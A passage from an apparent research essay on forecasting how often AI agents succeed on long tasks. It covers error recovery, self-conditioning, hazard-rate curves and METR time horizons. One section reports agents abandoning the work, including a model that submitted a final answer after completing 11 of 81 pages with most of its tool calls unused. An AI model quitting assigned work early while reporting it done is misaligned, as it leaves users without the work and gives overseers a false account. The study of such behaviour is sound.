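| Published projection | 42% | 36% | 33% | 30% | 24% |
| Average over the invented mix | 41% | 36% | 34% | 30% | 24% |
| 0.61 raised to the number of steps | 2% | 0.06% | 0.005% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

If this explanation is right, the 24% success rate at 100 steps is an average that does not describe a typical agent. In the hypothetical mix, a quarter of the combinations almost always succeed at that length and the rest almost never do.

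Averaging has a similar effect on the observed results. When Mittal pooled the models' results on the three kinds of task that don't involve tool use, each doubling of length cut the odds of success by about a third. At that rate, a 50% success rate falls to 39% when the task doubles in length, while the product forecast gives 25%. The pooled success rate therefore falls more slowly than an exponential curve, even though such a curve can fit most of the individual combinations.

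### Two misses and ten models

*Beyond pass@1* also reports that success falls faster than the product forecast. Its 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing were sorted into four bands by how long they would take a person. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with a standard agent loop.

The researchers treat tasks in the second band as twice as long as those in the first, and tasks in the third as four times as long. In one of their two examples, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks, which implies 33.0% in the third band, but achieved 22.2%. In the other, Mistral Nemo succeeded on 53.5% of the shortest tasks, which implies 28.6% in the second band, but achieved 12.1%.

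Applying the same rule to all ten models, and doubling the length once more for the longest tasks, gives a different picture:

| Time for a person | Assumed length | Average forecast | Average observed | Models below their forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 1 | – | 76.3% | – |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 2 | 62% | 59.8% | 6 of 10 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 4 | 46% | 50.5% | 2 of 10 |
| Over 2 hours | 8 | 29% | 52.1% | None |

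Success falls a little faster than forecast at first and then levels off, so every model does better than forecast on the longest tasks. Even Mistral Nemo succeeds on 12.1% of tasks in the third band, against a forecast of 8.2%. The assumed task lengths also favor the product forecast. A two-hour task takes a person at least 24 times as long as a five-minute one, and using that ratio as the exponent would make the forecast far lower.

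However, the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do here. The researchers found that document tasks taking a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, agents' scores, which included credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Part of any shortfall may come from the test's budget of 120,000 input tokens per run, which was the same for short and long tasks.

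### Can correlated errors explain a shortfall?

The explanation in *Beyond pass@1* is that errors are positively correlated, since an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it. As noted earlier, positive correlation between two steps raises the chance that both go right. The paper's appendix nevertheless gives an upper limit on success over *T* steps that falls as correlation rises:

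exp(−ε*T* − ρε²*T*(*T* − 1)/2),

where ε is the error rate and ρε² is the covariance between the errors at any two steps.

Perfectly correlated errors are a counterexample to the formula. If the error rate is 1% and the task has 100 steps, every step is wrong in 1% of runs and right in the rest. The success rate is then 99%, compared with 37% if the errors are independent. The formula gives a limit of about 10^−22.

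The paper also cites runs that ended before the agent completed the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. But harder first subtasks in the longer tasks could equally explain this rise.

The explanation also has a more basic problem. The product forecast already treats a run as lost at its first error, so later errors can't lower success further. They matter only when the agent can recover. Long runs can then fall short because corrected errors make new ones more likely, or because errors become harder to correct as the work grows.

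### Self-conditioning

It is hard to tell from records of ordinary runs whether one error causes another. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, in which edits by GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. They warn that a difficult task could cause both the first failure and the later ones.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* avoids this problem by inserting errors deliberately. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, adds its number to a running total and reports the new total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

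All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, except the two smallest, were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

The researchers count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure can't fall just because an old mistake carries forward, but it still fell as runs went on. The models were nearly perfect when asked only to look up numbers or only to add pairs of them, so the difficulty was in combining these operations while updating the total.

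To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the first turn even when all the earlier answers were correct, so the length of the conversation lowered accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors. The tendency of a model to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors is called *self-conditioning*. A likely reason for it is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, including its mistakes.

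The larger models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, with several hundred billion parameters or more each, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still did worse when it contained planted errors.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better, and Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right rather than to continue the text. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, which may have helped them approach each turn afresh. Telling Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect. Telling models to check their earlier totals did not remove it either, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

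Gemma 3 12B also kept an accurate total for longer when it was shown only the most recent turns, since the last total contains everything it needs from earlier ones. But when Mittal shortened the history in the three kinds of task without tool use, each doubling in length cut the odds of success by half instead of by a third, presumably because the shortened history had lost useful work as well as mistakes.

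It is unclear how common self-conditioning is in real work. The researchers read other people's notes on failed runs and estimated that about 20% of failures in GAIA (general research questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) looked similar to self-conditioning. They acknowledged that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

### Why short runs can miss it

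Self-conditioning can be almost invisible in short runs and still ruin a forecast. Suppose that the agent in the running example starts with an error rate of 2%, but each error it makes adds one percentage point, even after the agent has corrected it. To keep the calculation simple, assume that every error ends at once, in failure one time in six and in recovery otherwise. The share of runs that have not failed after *N* steps is then

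(*p* / (1 − 5(1 − *p*)/6))², where *p* = e^(−0.01*N*).

| Length | Constant error rate | Each error adds one point |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 93.6% | 93.0% |
| 200 steps | 51% | 23% |

(The earlier calculation gave 54% at 200 steps for a constant rate because it allowed for the time errors take to resolve.) A test of 100 runs could not detect the difference at 20 steps, where most runs contain no errors. At 200 steps, the difference more than halves the number of surviving runs.

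Agents' mistakes cluster, but clustering alone is weak evidence of this effect. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) studied about 7,000 runs in which 22 models used tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Lee counts a tool call as off-path if at most half of the successful runs on that task used the tool. An off-path call raised the chance that the next call would also be off-path by 22.7 percentage points, more than doubling the baseline of 18.1%.

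The three-state model already allows for several bad steps in a row, since in the example an agent in error has a 70% chance of still being in error after the next step. Its forecast will be too high only if errors still have effects after they are corrected. Off-path calls are also not necessarily errors, and the increase was almost as large in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7 points).

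Lee also found that straying from the usual tools mattered less in longer tasks, perhaps because longer tasks give an agent more chances to correct course. This is some evidence against the idea that early mistakes do more damage the longer a task is. But the correlation was weak (−0.25), and the tasks took only about 20 turns on average.

Newer training methods may make agents better at recovering from their own mistakes. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) inserted a wrong action just before the step under test. Agents trained by reinforcement learning over whole tasks recovered better from these errors, but their individual actions were not otherwise consistently better. A forecaster who measured only the error rate would miss this improvement.

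### Recovery on larger tasks

A forecast that uses the recovery rate from short tasks will be too high if agents recover less often on long ones. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SkillHorizon* with five recent models, including Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,050 tasks in seven simulated business settings. They measured task size by the number of tokens in a reference solution's tool calls and their results, from 64,000 or fewer ("64K") to about a million ("1M"). The reference solutions for the largest tasks use roughly 10 to 20 times as many operations as those for the smallest.

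Each task consists of many smaller goals, such as publishing a page or repairing a device. When a piece of work fails a check, the agent can correct it and try again. The researchers followed each failed goal to see whether it later passed:

| Recovered | 64K tasks | 1M tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Within three further checks | 84.4% | 69.6% |
| Within seven further checks | 87.9% | 73.0% |
| By the end of the run | 88.7% | 74.1% |

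The share of failed goals that agents never corrected thus rose from 11% to 26%, a factor of 2.3. The long-run hazard is roughly proportional to the share of errors that end in failure. In the running example, a similar increase in that share, from 17% to 38%, would lower the chance of reaching step 200 without failure from 54% to 23%.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because larger tasks also have more dependencies between their parts, which may make their errors harder to fix. Lost context may also contribute. Pieces of work passed their first check 84.5% of the time when the earlier results they needed were still in the agent's context, but 77.2% of the time when the software had removed those results.

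Agents had stopped working on many of the uncorrected goals. In the 1M tasks, 2.3% of failed goals went through seven further checks without passing, while 24.7% never passed but had fewer than seven further checks. Agents also often ended the whole task early. Among failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer, the share with less than a quarter of the goals complete and more than half of the permitted tool calls unused rose from 2.4% to 54.0%. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 11 of 81 pages, used 172 of its 1,715 permitted calls, and submitted its answer again when the software asked it to confirm. The basic three-state model does not account for an agent that stops while still on track, so a forecaster would have to add a separate probability of quitting.

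The software around the model also affects these results. On 50 of the finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 18% of the time with the study's standard software and 84% with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which used different tools and managed the context differently. Error and recovery rates measured with one would be of little use for predicting success with the other.

Lower recovery did not always put success below the product forecast. For Grok 4.6, the strongest of the five models, raising the success rate on 256K tasks to the fourth power gives a forecast for 1M tasks:

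| Setting | Observed at 256K | Forecast for 1M | Observed at 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reviews | 80% | 41% | 0% |
| Factory production | 47% | 5% | 0% |
| Equipment maintenance | 63% | 16% | 70% |
| Finance | 37% | 2% | 20% |
| Social media campaigns | 97% | 87% | 93% |
| Travel and freight | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Document management | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 75% | 50% | 52% |

The average forecast is off by only two percentage points, but the forecast for research reviews is 41 points too high and the one for equipment maintenance is 54 points too low. Each setting had 30 tasks of each size, so chance can't account for the largest gaps.

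## Forecasts when task length is measured in human time

The best-known forecasts of agents' success on long tasks measure task length in human time instead of steps. METR describes each model by its *50% time horizon*, the human completion time at which a fitted curve predicts the model has a 50% chance of success. Human time is convenient because project planners can usually estimate how long an employee would need, but not how many steps an agent would take. However, it is only indirectly linked to the agent's error and recovery rates.

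### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks. The easiest, such as picking out a shell script from four file names, take seconds. One of the harder ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. The researchers timed professionals with an average of five years' experience on most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. Each model then attempted each task about eight times.

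For each model, they fitted a curve with two parameters. If *t* is the task's human time, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time, also called log-logistic. The odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^β, so each doubling of the length divides the odds by 2^β. The length at which the model succeeds with any other probability *p* is *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% success gives *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

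OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the study, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.77 and 1. From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon of leading models doubled every 207 days, and the 80% horizon every 204 days.

### Constant hazard

The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but does not explain why. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simpler curve, which explains the decline by assuming that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time. Success then declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. This is the product forecast with human minutes in place of steps. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and the forecast for an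 hour's work is the same whether it is one task or six ten-minute tasks in a row.

The constant-hazard curve has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32 times as long, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. But 0.25 was the high end of the range that Kwa and colleagues found, so the constant-hazard curve would have overestimated the 80% horizon for most models.

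Ord took the good fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". The second conclusion does not follow, because the three-state chain also has a constant hazard after its first few steps, even when agents recover from five errors in six. A constant hazard means that the rates are steady, but an agent could have one by making few errors and recovering from none, or by making many and recovering from most.

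Human success rates did not fit a constant hazard. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would predict 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it, which understates the gap.) One possible reason is that people are better at correcting mistakes. Another is that the data pool people of different abilities. Stronger people account for more of the successes on longer tasks, so the average would fall more slowly than a constant hazard predicts even if each person's hazard were constant.

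### A hazard that falls

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use for survival times when the risk may change with age. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

When the shape *k* is 1, this is the constant-hazard curve. The hazard falls as tasks get longer if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The hazard is proportional to *t*^(*k* − 1), so when *k* is 0.6 it falls by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

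Every model had a shape parameter below 1. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a value of about 0.37. Stronger models had a lower hazard overall but not a lower shape parameter. Hamilton warns that there is too little data to estimate two related parameters precisely, especially for weak models that fail almost every task. Hamilton also warns that longer tasks in the collection are more difficult, so the curve mixes the effects of length and difficulty.

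These shapes agree with METR's original results, where the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A Weibull curve with that gap has a shape between 0.63 and 0.82. METR's curve also implies a falling hazard whenever its slope is 1 or less.

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. Ord did not rely on the better fit alone, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but was persuaded because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The title overstates the evidence, though, because the curves are fitted across different tasks and so cannot show how the hazard changes within a run.

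### An agent with a four-hour horizon

The three curves can have the same 50% horizon and still give very different forecasts at other task lengths. The table is for an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours.

| Human time | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.7% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| 15 minutes | 96% | 88% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 75% |
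| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 14% |
| 160 hours | Practically zero | 0.2% | 5% |

A 16-hour task lasts four half-lives, so the constant-hazard forecast is a 0.5^4, or 6%, chance of success. The Weibull curve gives 0.5^(4^0.6) = 0.5^2.30, or 20%, and the log-logistic curve gives 1/(1 + 4^0.8) = 1/(1 + 3.03), or 25%.

The constant-hazard curve predicts the highest success rates on short tasks and the lowest on long ones. An agent whose hazard falls with task length must fail more often on short tasks to have the same 50% success rate at four hours. The 80% horizon is 36 minutes under the Weibull curve and 42 minutes under the log-logistic curve, compared with 77 minutes under constant hazard.

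The Weibull and log-logistic curves hardly differ between 15 minutes and 16 hours, where most of the data are. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for another seven. The curves differ more at the extremes. In this example, the 99% horizon is 12 seconds under the Weibull and 46 seconds under the log-logistic. The gap is wider with the parameters fitted to METR's data, where Ord puts the Weibull figure at a twentieth of the log-logistic one. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible curve before seeing the data, but regards the 99% horizon as deeply uncertain.

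Choosing between the log-logistic and Weibull curves with more short tasks would take a very large number of them. Hamilton estimates more than 10,000 to 20,000 if failure rates are around 0.01%. With 16-hour tasks, distinguishing a 20% success rate from 25% would take about 660 independent tasks by the usual statistical standard. With 160-hour tasks, about 32 would be enough, because the chance of at least one success among them is 80% under the log-logistic curve and 6% under the Weibull. These calculations treat both curves as exact, so a real test would need more tasks, but very long tasks are clearly the most informative.

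### How METR's modeling choices affect the forecast

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry of METR examined the curve fitting, mostly for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. METR had just removed a mistaken penalty on steep slopes from its fitting procedure, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

A more persistent problem is that failures on very easy tasks distort forecasts for very hard ones. METR fits its curve by choosing the parameters that make the results most probable. If the curve gives a one-minute task a 99.9% chance of success and the model fails it, the logarithmic penalty is 6.9, ten times the penalty for failing a task with a 50% chance. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it predicts more success on long tasks. Barry demonstrated this by changing every result on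 tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This improved Opus 4.6's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

Barry tried several remedies, including thicker-tailed curves, a ceiling of 99.5% on predicted success, and a single slope shared by all models. Three of the fits imply the following forecasts for Opus 4.6 on tasks longer than any in the collection:

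| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 40 hours | Success at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, the model's own slope | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 33% | 18% |
| Weibull | 11 hours | 1.1 hours | 27% | 8% |
| Log-logistic, one slope for all models | 8 hours | 1.6 hours | 21% | 8% |

When Barry tested the curves on held-out families of tasks, the logistic curve with a shared slope did best, and the Weibull and most of the other logistic versions did nearly as well. But the held-out families covered almost the same range of lengths as the rest. Testing extrapolation would require removing every task above some length, such as four hours, and predicting success on them from the shorter tasks.

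The choice of tasks affects the horizon estimate more than the choice of curve does. Excluding METR's public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because the model had scored highly on a few machine-learning tasks among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of them.

### Errors in the human times

Human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times. If a task recorded as 20 hours really takes 10, a model's success on it inflates the estimate of that model's horizon. The noise also makes the curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon.

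Nobody can remove the noise directly, so Barry added more, measured how the estimates changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7.6. It also brought the estimates from different curves closer together, with most between 7 and 8 hours. But Barry could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole analysis. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because METR's averages leave out people who would have needed longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

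A systematic error of this kind can cancel out of a forecast, because all three curves depend only on the ratio *t*/*h*. If every recorded time is twice as long as it should be, the horizon is too, and the forecast for a new task timed in the same way doesn't change.

The forecast can be wrong if the people who time the new task differ from those whose times were used to measure the agent's horizon. On a small set of problems in METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and that agents' success matched what the contractors' times predicted. Suppose a maintainer estimates that a repair will take an hour. The log-logistic forecast for the agent with a four-hour horizon is then 75%. But if a contractor would need 5 to 18 hours, and METR's scale is based on people like the contractor, the forecast should be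 between 46% and 23%.

### Equal ratios, unequal difficulty

All three curves also assume that a tenfold increase in human time has a comparable effect from any starting point. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their reanalysis, which found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. In their models, the logarithm of the odds of success is α − β*f*(log *t*), where α is the AI model's ability, *t* is the human time, and *f* is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty. In METR's version, *f* is a straight line.

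They compared their two models with METR's shared-slope curve by predicting held-out families of tasks, using four scores and three task weightings. Their models scored better in all 12 comparisons. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, while the curves nearly coincide for the strongest AI models. The flat stretch therefore makes little difference to current horizon estimates.

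With a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8, METR's curve gives 98% success on 2-minute tasks and 84% on 30-minute tasks. But if difficulty barely changes over that range, the two success rates will be almost equal. A forecaster who had only these tasks might then conclude that length hardly matters and be far too optimistic about a 16-hour task.

Difficulty could level off again, or rise steeply, beyond the longest tasks measured so far. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the straight-line relation to continue past 30 hours. If difficulty rises sharply there, all three forecasts for Opus 4.6 at 40 hours will be too high, even if their curves fit the shorter tasks well.

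They also found that repeated runs on the same task have the same outcome far more often than METR's shared-slope curve implies. If each run succeeded independently with the probability given by the curve, about 60% of the sets of runs by one AI model on one task would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A 50% success rate at a given length therefore mostly reflects a mix of tasks that the model nearly always solves and tasks that it almost never solves, so trying a particular four-hour task twice is unlikely to help much.

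### Longer tasks

METR has expanded its task collection twice. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the first expansion, in January, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The horizons of previously measured models changed, which METR attributes mainly to the new tasks and to chance differences between runs.

The new collection soon had few tasks that Opus 4.6 could never solve. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that, of 19 software tasks with estimated times above eight hours, it solved 14 at least once and 4 reliably. Because it failed so few of the longest tasks, the 95% interval for its 50% horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With the slope held fixed, the log-logistic forecast for 40-hour tasks ranges from 23% to 57% across that interval, which is more than the forecasts differ between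 curves.

The second extension was Kinniment and colleagues' update of November 20, 2026. It added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports the main results, which are that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

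Those results don't show whether the curves from the January collection would have forecast success on the longer tasks. A forecaster could test this by using each model's January parameters to calculate its chance of success on every new task, then scoring the forecasts against the runs. For Opus 4.6, about 35 independent 40-hour tasks could rule out a constant hazard with a 12-hour horizon, which implies 10% success, if the true rate is near 27%. Distinguishing the Weibull curve from the two log-logistic curves would take hundreds of tasks of that length.

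The open-ended tasks would make such a test hard to interpret because, as with Vending-Bench, a wrong forecast could come from the kind of work instead of its length. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A fair comparison therefore uses only the new tasks that resemble the old ones.

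### Converting steps into human time

The three-state chain gives its forecast in steps, so comparing it with a time horizon requires converting steps to human time. In the running example, success falls to 50% at 202 steps. Suppose the 20-step tasks take a person ten minutes, which is a rate of two steps per minute. If that rate holds for longer tasks, 202 steps correspond to 101 minutes, and the agent's 50% horizon is about 1.7 hours.

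But the number of steps per hour of human time may change with task length. If doubling the human time *t* increases the number of steps by only half, the count grows roughly as *t*^0.6, and 202 steps correspond to about 7.9 hours. With the same error, recovery and loss rates, the horizon is then nearly five times as long as it would be with a constant number of steps per hour.

This conversion also changes the shape of the curve. The chain's success rate falls by a constant factor per step, at least after the first few steps. If the number of steps grows as *t*^0.6, where *t* is human time, success therefore follows a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6. The same runs could then show a constant hazard per step and a falling hazard per human minute.

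The exchange rate also depends on the kind of work, as *Beyond pass@1* showed with document and software tasks, so a forecaster should measure it separately for each kind of task, over the full range of lengths.

Even with a correct exchange rate, the forecast works only if the four-hour task is like a series of the ten-minute ones, with errors as common and as easy to repair. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, for example when resources were limited or the environment kept changing. If long tasks are also messier, rates measured on short ones will give a horizon that is too long.

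Human time may also be a weak guide to difficulty outside software. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test in which agents operate a computer through its screen, compares the estimated human time for each task with agents' results. Of the tasks estimated to take a person over two hours, 76% were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those under half an hour. Only 11% of these short tasks were easy. This is probably because seeing and clicking are effortless for people but not for agents, so a short task can contain many steps where an agent may fail.

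### Why the trend is not a forecast for one model

The well-known growth in time horizons from one model to the next can be used to forecast when later agents will reach longer horizons, but not how often a given agent will succeed at longer tasks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an agent with a 16-hour horizon should appear about seven months after one with a four-hour horizon. The earlier agent will still succeed at 16-hour tasks only 6% to 25% of the time.

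A forecast from the trend can also be wrong when the curves for individual models are right, and the reverse can happen too. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the prediction much too low. The mistake was about how fast new models would improve, and it doesn't show whether the curve for the five-hour model correctly predicted that model's own success on 12-hour tasks.

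A forecast for one model holds its error and recovery rates fixed, but new models have different rates. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by the later o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its runs, and o1 did so in 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The samples are small and o1's failures came from harder tasks, but the counts suggest that part of the growth in time horizons comes from better recovery.

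Predicting when new models will succeed 80% of the time at the task length where today's best succeed half the time requires both the trend and the curve. If the curve keeps its shape, as Hamilton's fits suggest it roughly has, the horizon must grow by the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. Under a constant hazard, that ratio is 3.1, which would take about six months at the November rate. Under a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, the ratio is 5.7, which would take nine months.

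## Finding out why a forecast missed

When a forecast for long tasks misses, the direction of the miss and how it changes with task length narrow down the cause. The table below compares observed success with a forecast that assumes constant error and recovery rates. In the table, "further and further" refers to the ratio between observed and forecast success, not the gap in percentage points.

| Observed success relative to the forecast | Possible cause | Check |
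|---|---|---|
| Further and further above it | Some tasks are riskier per step than others | Run each short task several times and see how often the results agree |
| Further and further below it, with more new errors late in runs | Errors make later errors more likely, even after the agent corrects them | Plant errors, correct them, and measure the error rate afterwards |
| Further and further below it, with more runs stuck in error | Recovery gets harder as an error ages | Restart runs at set distances after the same error |
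| Close up to some length, then far below it | Long tasks make a demand that short ones don't | Start agents from a correct state late in the task, or change how much context they keep |
| Below a step-by-step forecast by the same proportion at every length, but above a product of short-task success rates | The end of every task carries a one-off risk | Count failures in the final answer separately at each length |

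Several causes can act at once, so the shape of a miss only suggests which check to run first.

### Differences between tasks

Suppose an agent gets through each step with probability 0.999 on half of its tasks and 0.98 on the other half. Its success rate at 20 steps is (0.999^20 + 0.98^20)/2 = (0.980 + 0.668)/2, or 82%. A 200-step task contains ten such stretches, so a forecast based on that rate would be 0.82^10, or 14%. But the true success rate at 200 steps is (0.999^200 + 0.98^200)/2 = (0.819 + 0.018)/2, or 42%.

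| Steps | Safer half | Riskier half | All tasks | Product of 20-step stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 67% | 82% | 82% |
| 40 | 96% | 45% | 70% | 68% |
| 100 | 90% | 13% | 52% | 38% |
| 200 | 82% | 2% | 42% | 14% |
| 400 | 67% | 0.03% | 34% | 2% |

Runs on the riskier tasks fail early, so nearly all the runs that reach step 200 are on safer tasks. The average chance of failing at the next step therefore falls from 1.05% at the start to 0.14% by step 200, even though it stays constant on each task. The product forecast doesn't account for this fall because it treats every stretch as a new random draw from both kinds of task. The stayers in the study of American workers produced the same kind of gap between forecast and outcome.

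Task differences can also hide a rising hazard. Suppose the chance of failing at each step becomes seven times as high after step 20, on both kinds of task. The success rate at 200 steps is then 14%, the same as the product forecast. The forecast ignores both the task differences and the rising hazard, and these two large errors happen to cancel. Testing only at 200 steps would therefore seem to confirm the forecast, but testing at 40 steps would show that it is wrong, because the agent would succeed only 44% of the time there and the product forecast is 68%.

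Repeated runs of the short tasks can reveal differences in risk between tasks before anyone pays for a long run. If all tasks were equally risky, two runs of the same 20-step task would both succeed 0.82², or 68%, of the time. With the two kinds of task, they both succeed 70% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends this comparison as a simple check for hidden differences, with any number of runs per task. The gap here is so small that detecting it with two runs per task would take nearly 300 tasks. More runs per task help a lot, since ten runs of one task form 45 pairs.

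The 70% also equals the success rate at 40 steps in the table, because if the hazard on each task is constant, getting through 20 steps twice is just as likely as getting through 40 steps once. Similarly, the share of 20-step tasks on which all ten of ten runs succeed, 42% in this example, is a forecast of the success rate at 200 steps. A forecaster can therefore allow for differences between tasks without knowing how many kinds of task there are. The method still assumes that the hazard is constant within each task, and it ignores errors made in one 20-step stretch and recovered from in the next.

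Task differences also mislead people who look for a cause by comparing failed runs with successful ones. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) studied programs that predict whether a run will fail. They scored each predictor by the chance that a failed run gets a higher risk rating than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A predictor given only each task's failure rate scored up to 0.945 across all tasks, but 0.5 among runs of the same task. Monitors that used the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task.

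In one study's three main collections of runs, only 22% to 28% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure. These pairs are the useful ones for diagnosis, because a feature that distinguishes a pair's successes from its failures can't simply be a sign that the task is hard.

### What repeated runs add to time horizons

The same problem affects the claim that agents' hazards fall as a task goes on, which is based on fits like Hamilton's Weibull curves. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's log-logistic curve cannot support that claim. If the slope β is 1 or less, the curve can arise from a mix of tasks whose hazards differ from one another but stay constant within each task.

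Zhao's model gives each task its own difficulty *Z* and lets the hazard within tasks follow a Weibull shape *k*, so the chance of success at human time *t* is

*p* = exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*),

where *s* sets the time scale. As before, a *k* below 1 means a falling hazard and a *k* above 1 a rising one, but now within a single task. A log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any *k* that is at least β. A slope of 0.8 therefore fits a falling, constant or rising hazard. The same holds for Weibull fits, so a fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard, the fitted shape was 0.53.

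Running each task a second time supplies the missing information. The chance that both runs succeed is *p*², which equals exp(−*Z*(2^(1/*k*)*t*/*s*)^*k*). Two successes on a task of length *t* are therefore as likely as one success on a task 2^(1/*k*) times as long. With a constant hazard (*k* = 1), the longer task is twice as long, as in the example with 20 and 40 steps.

For an agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8, the formula gives these figures for four-hour tasks:

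| Hazard within a task | One run succeeds | Two runs of the same task both succeed |
|---|---|---|
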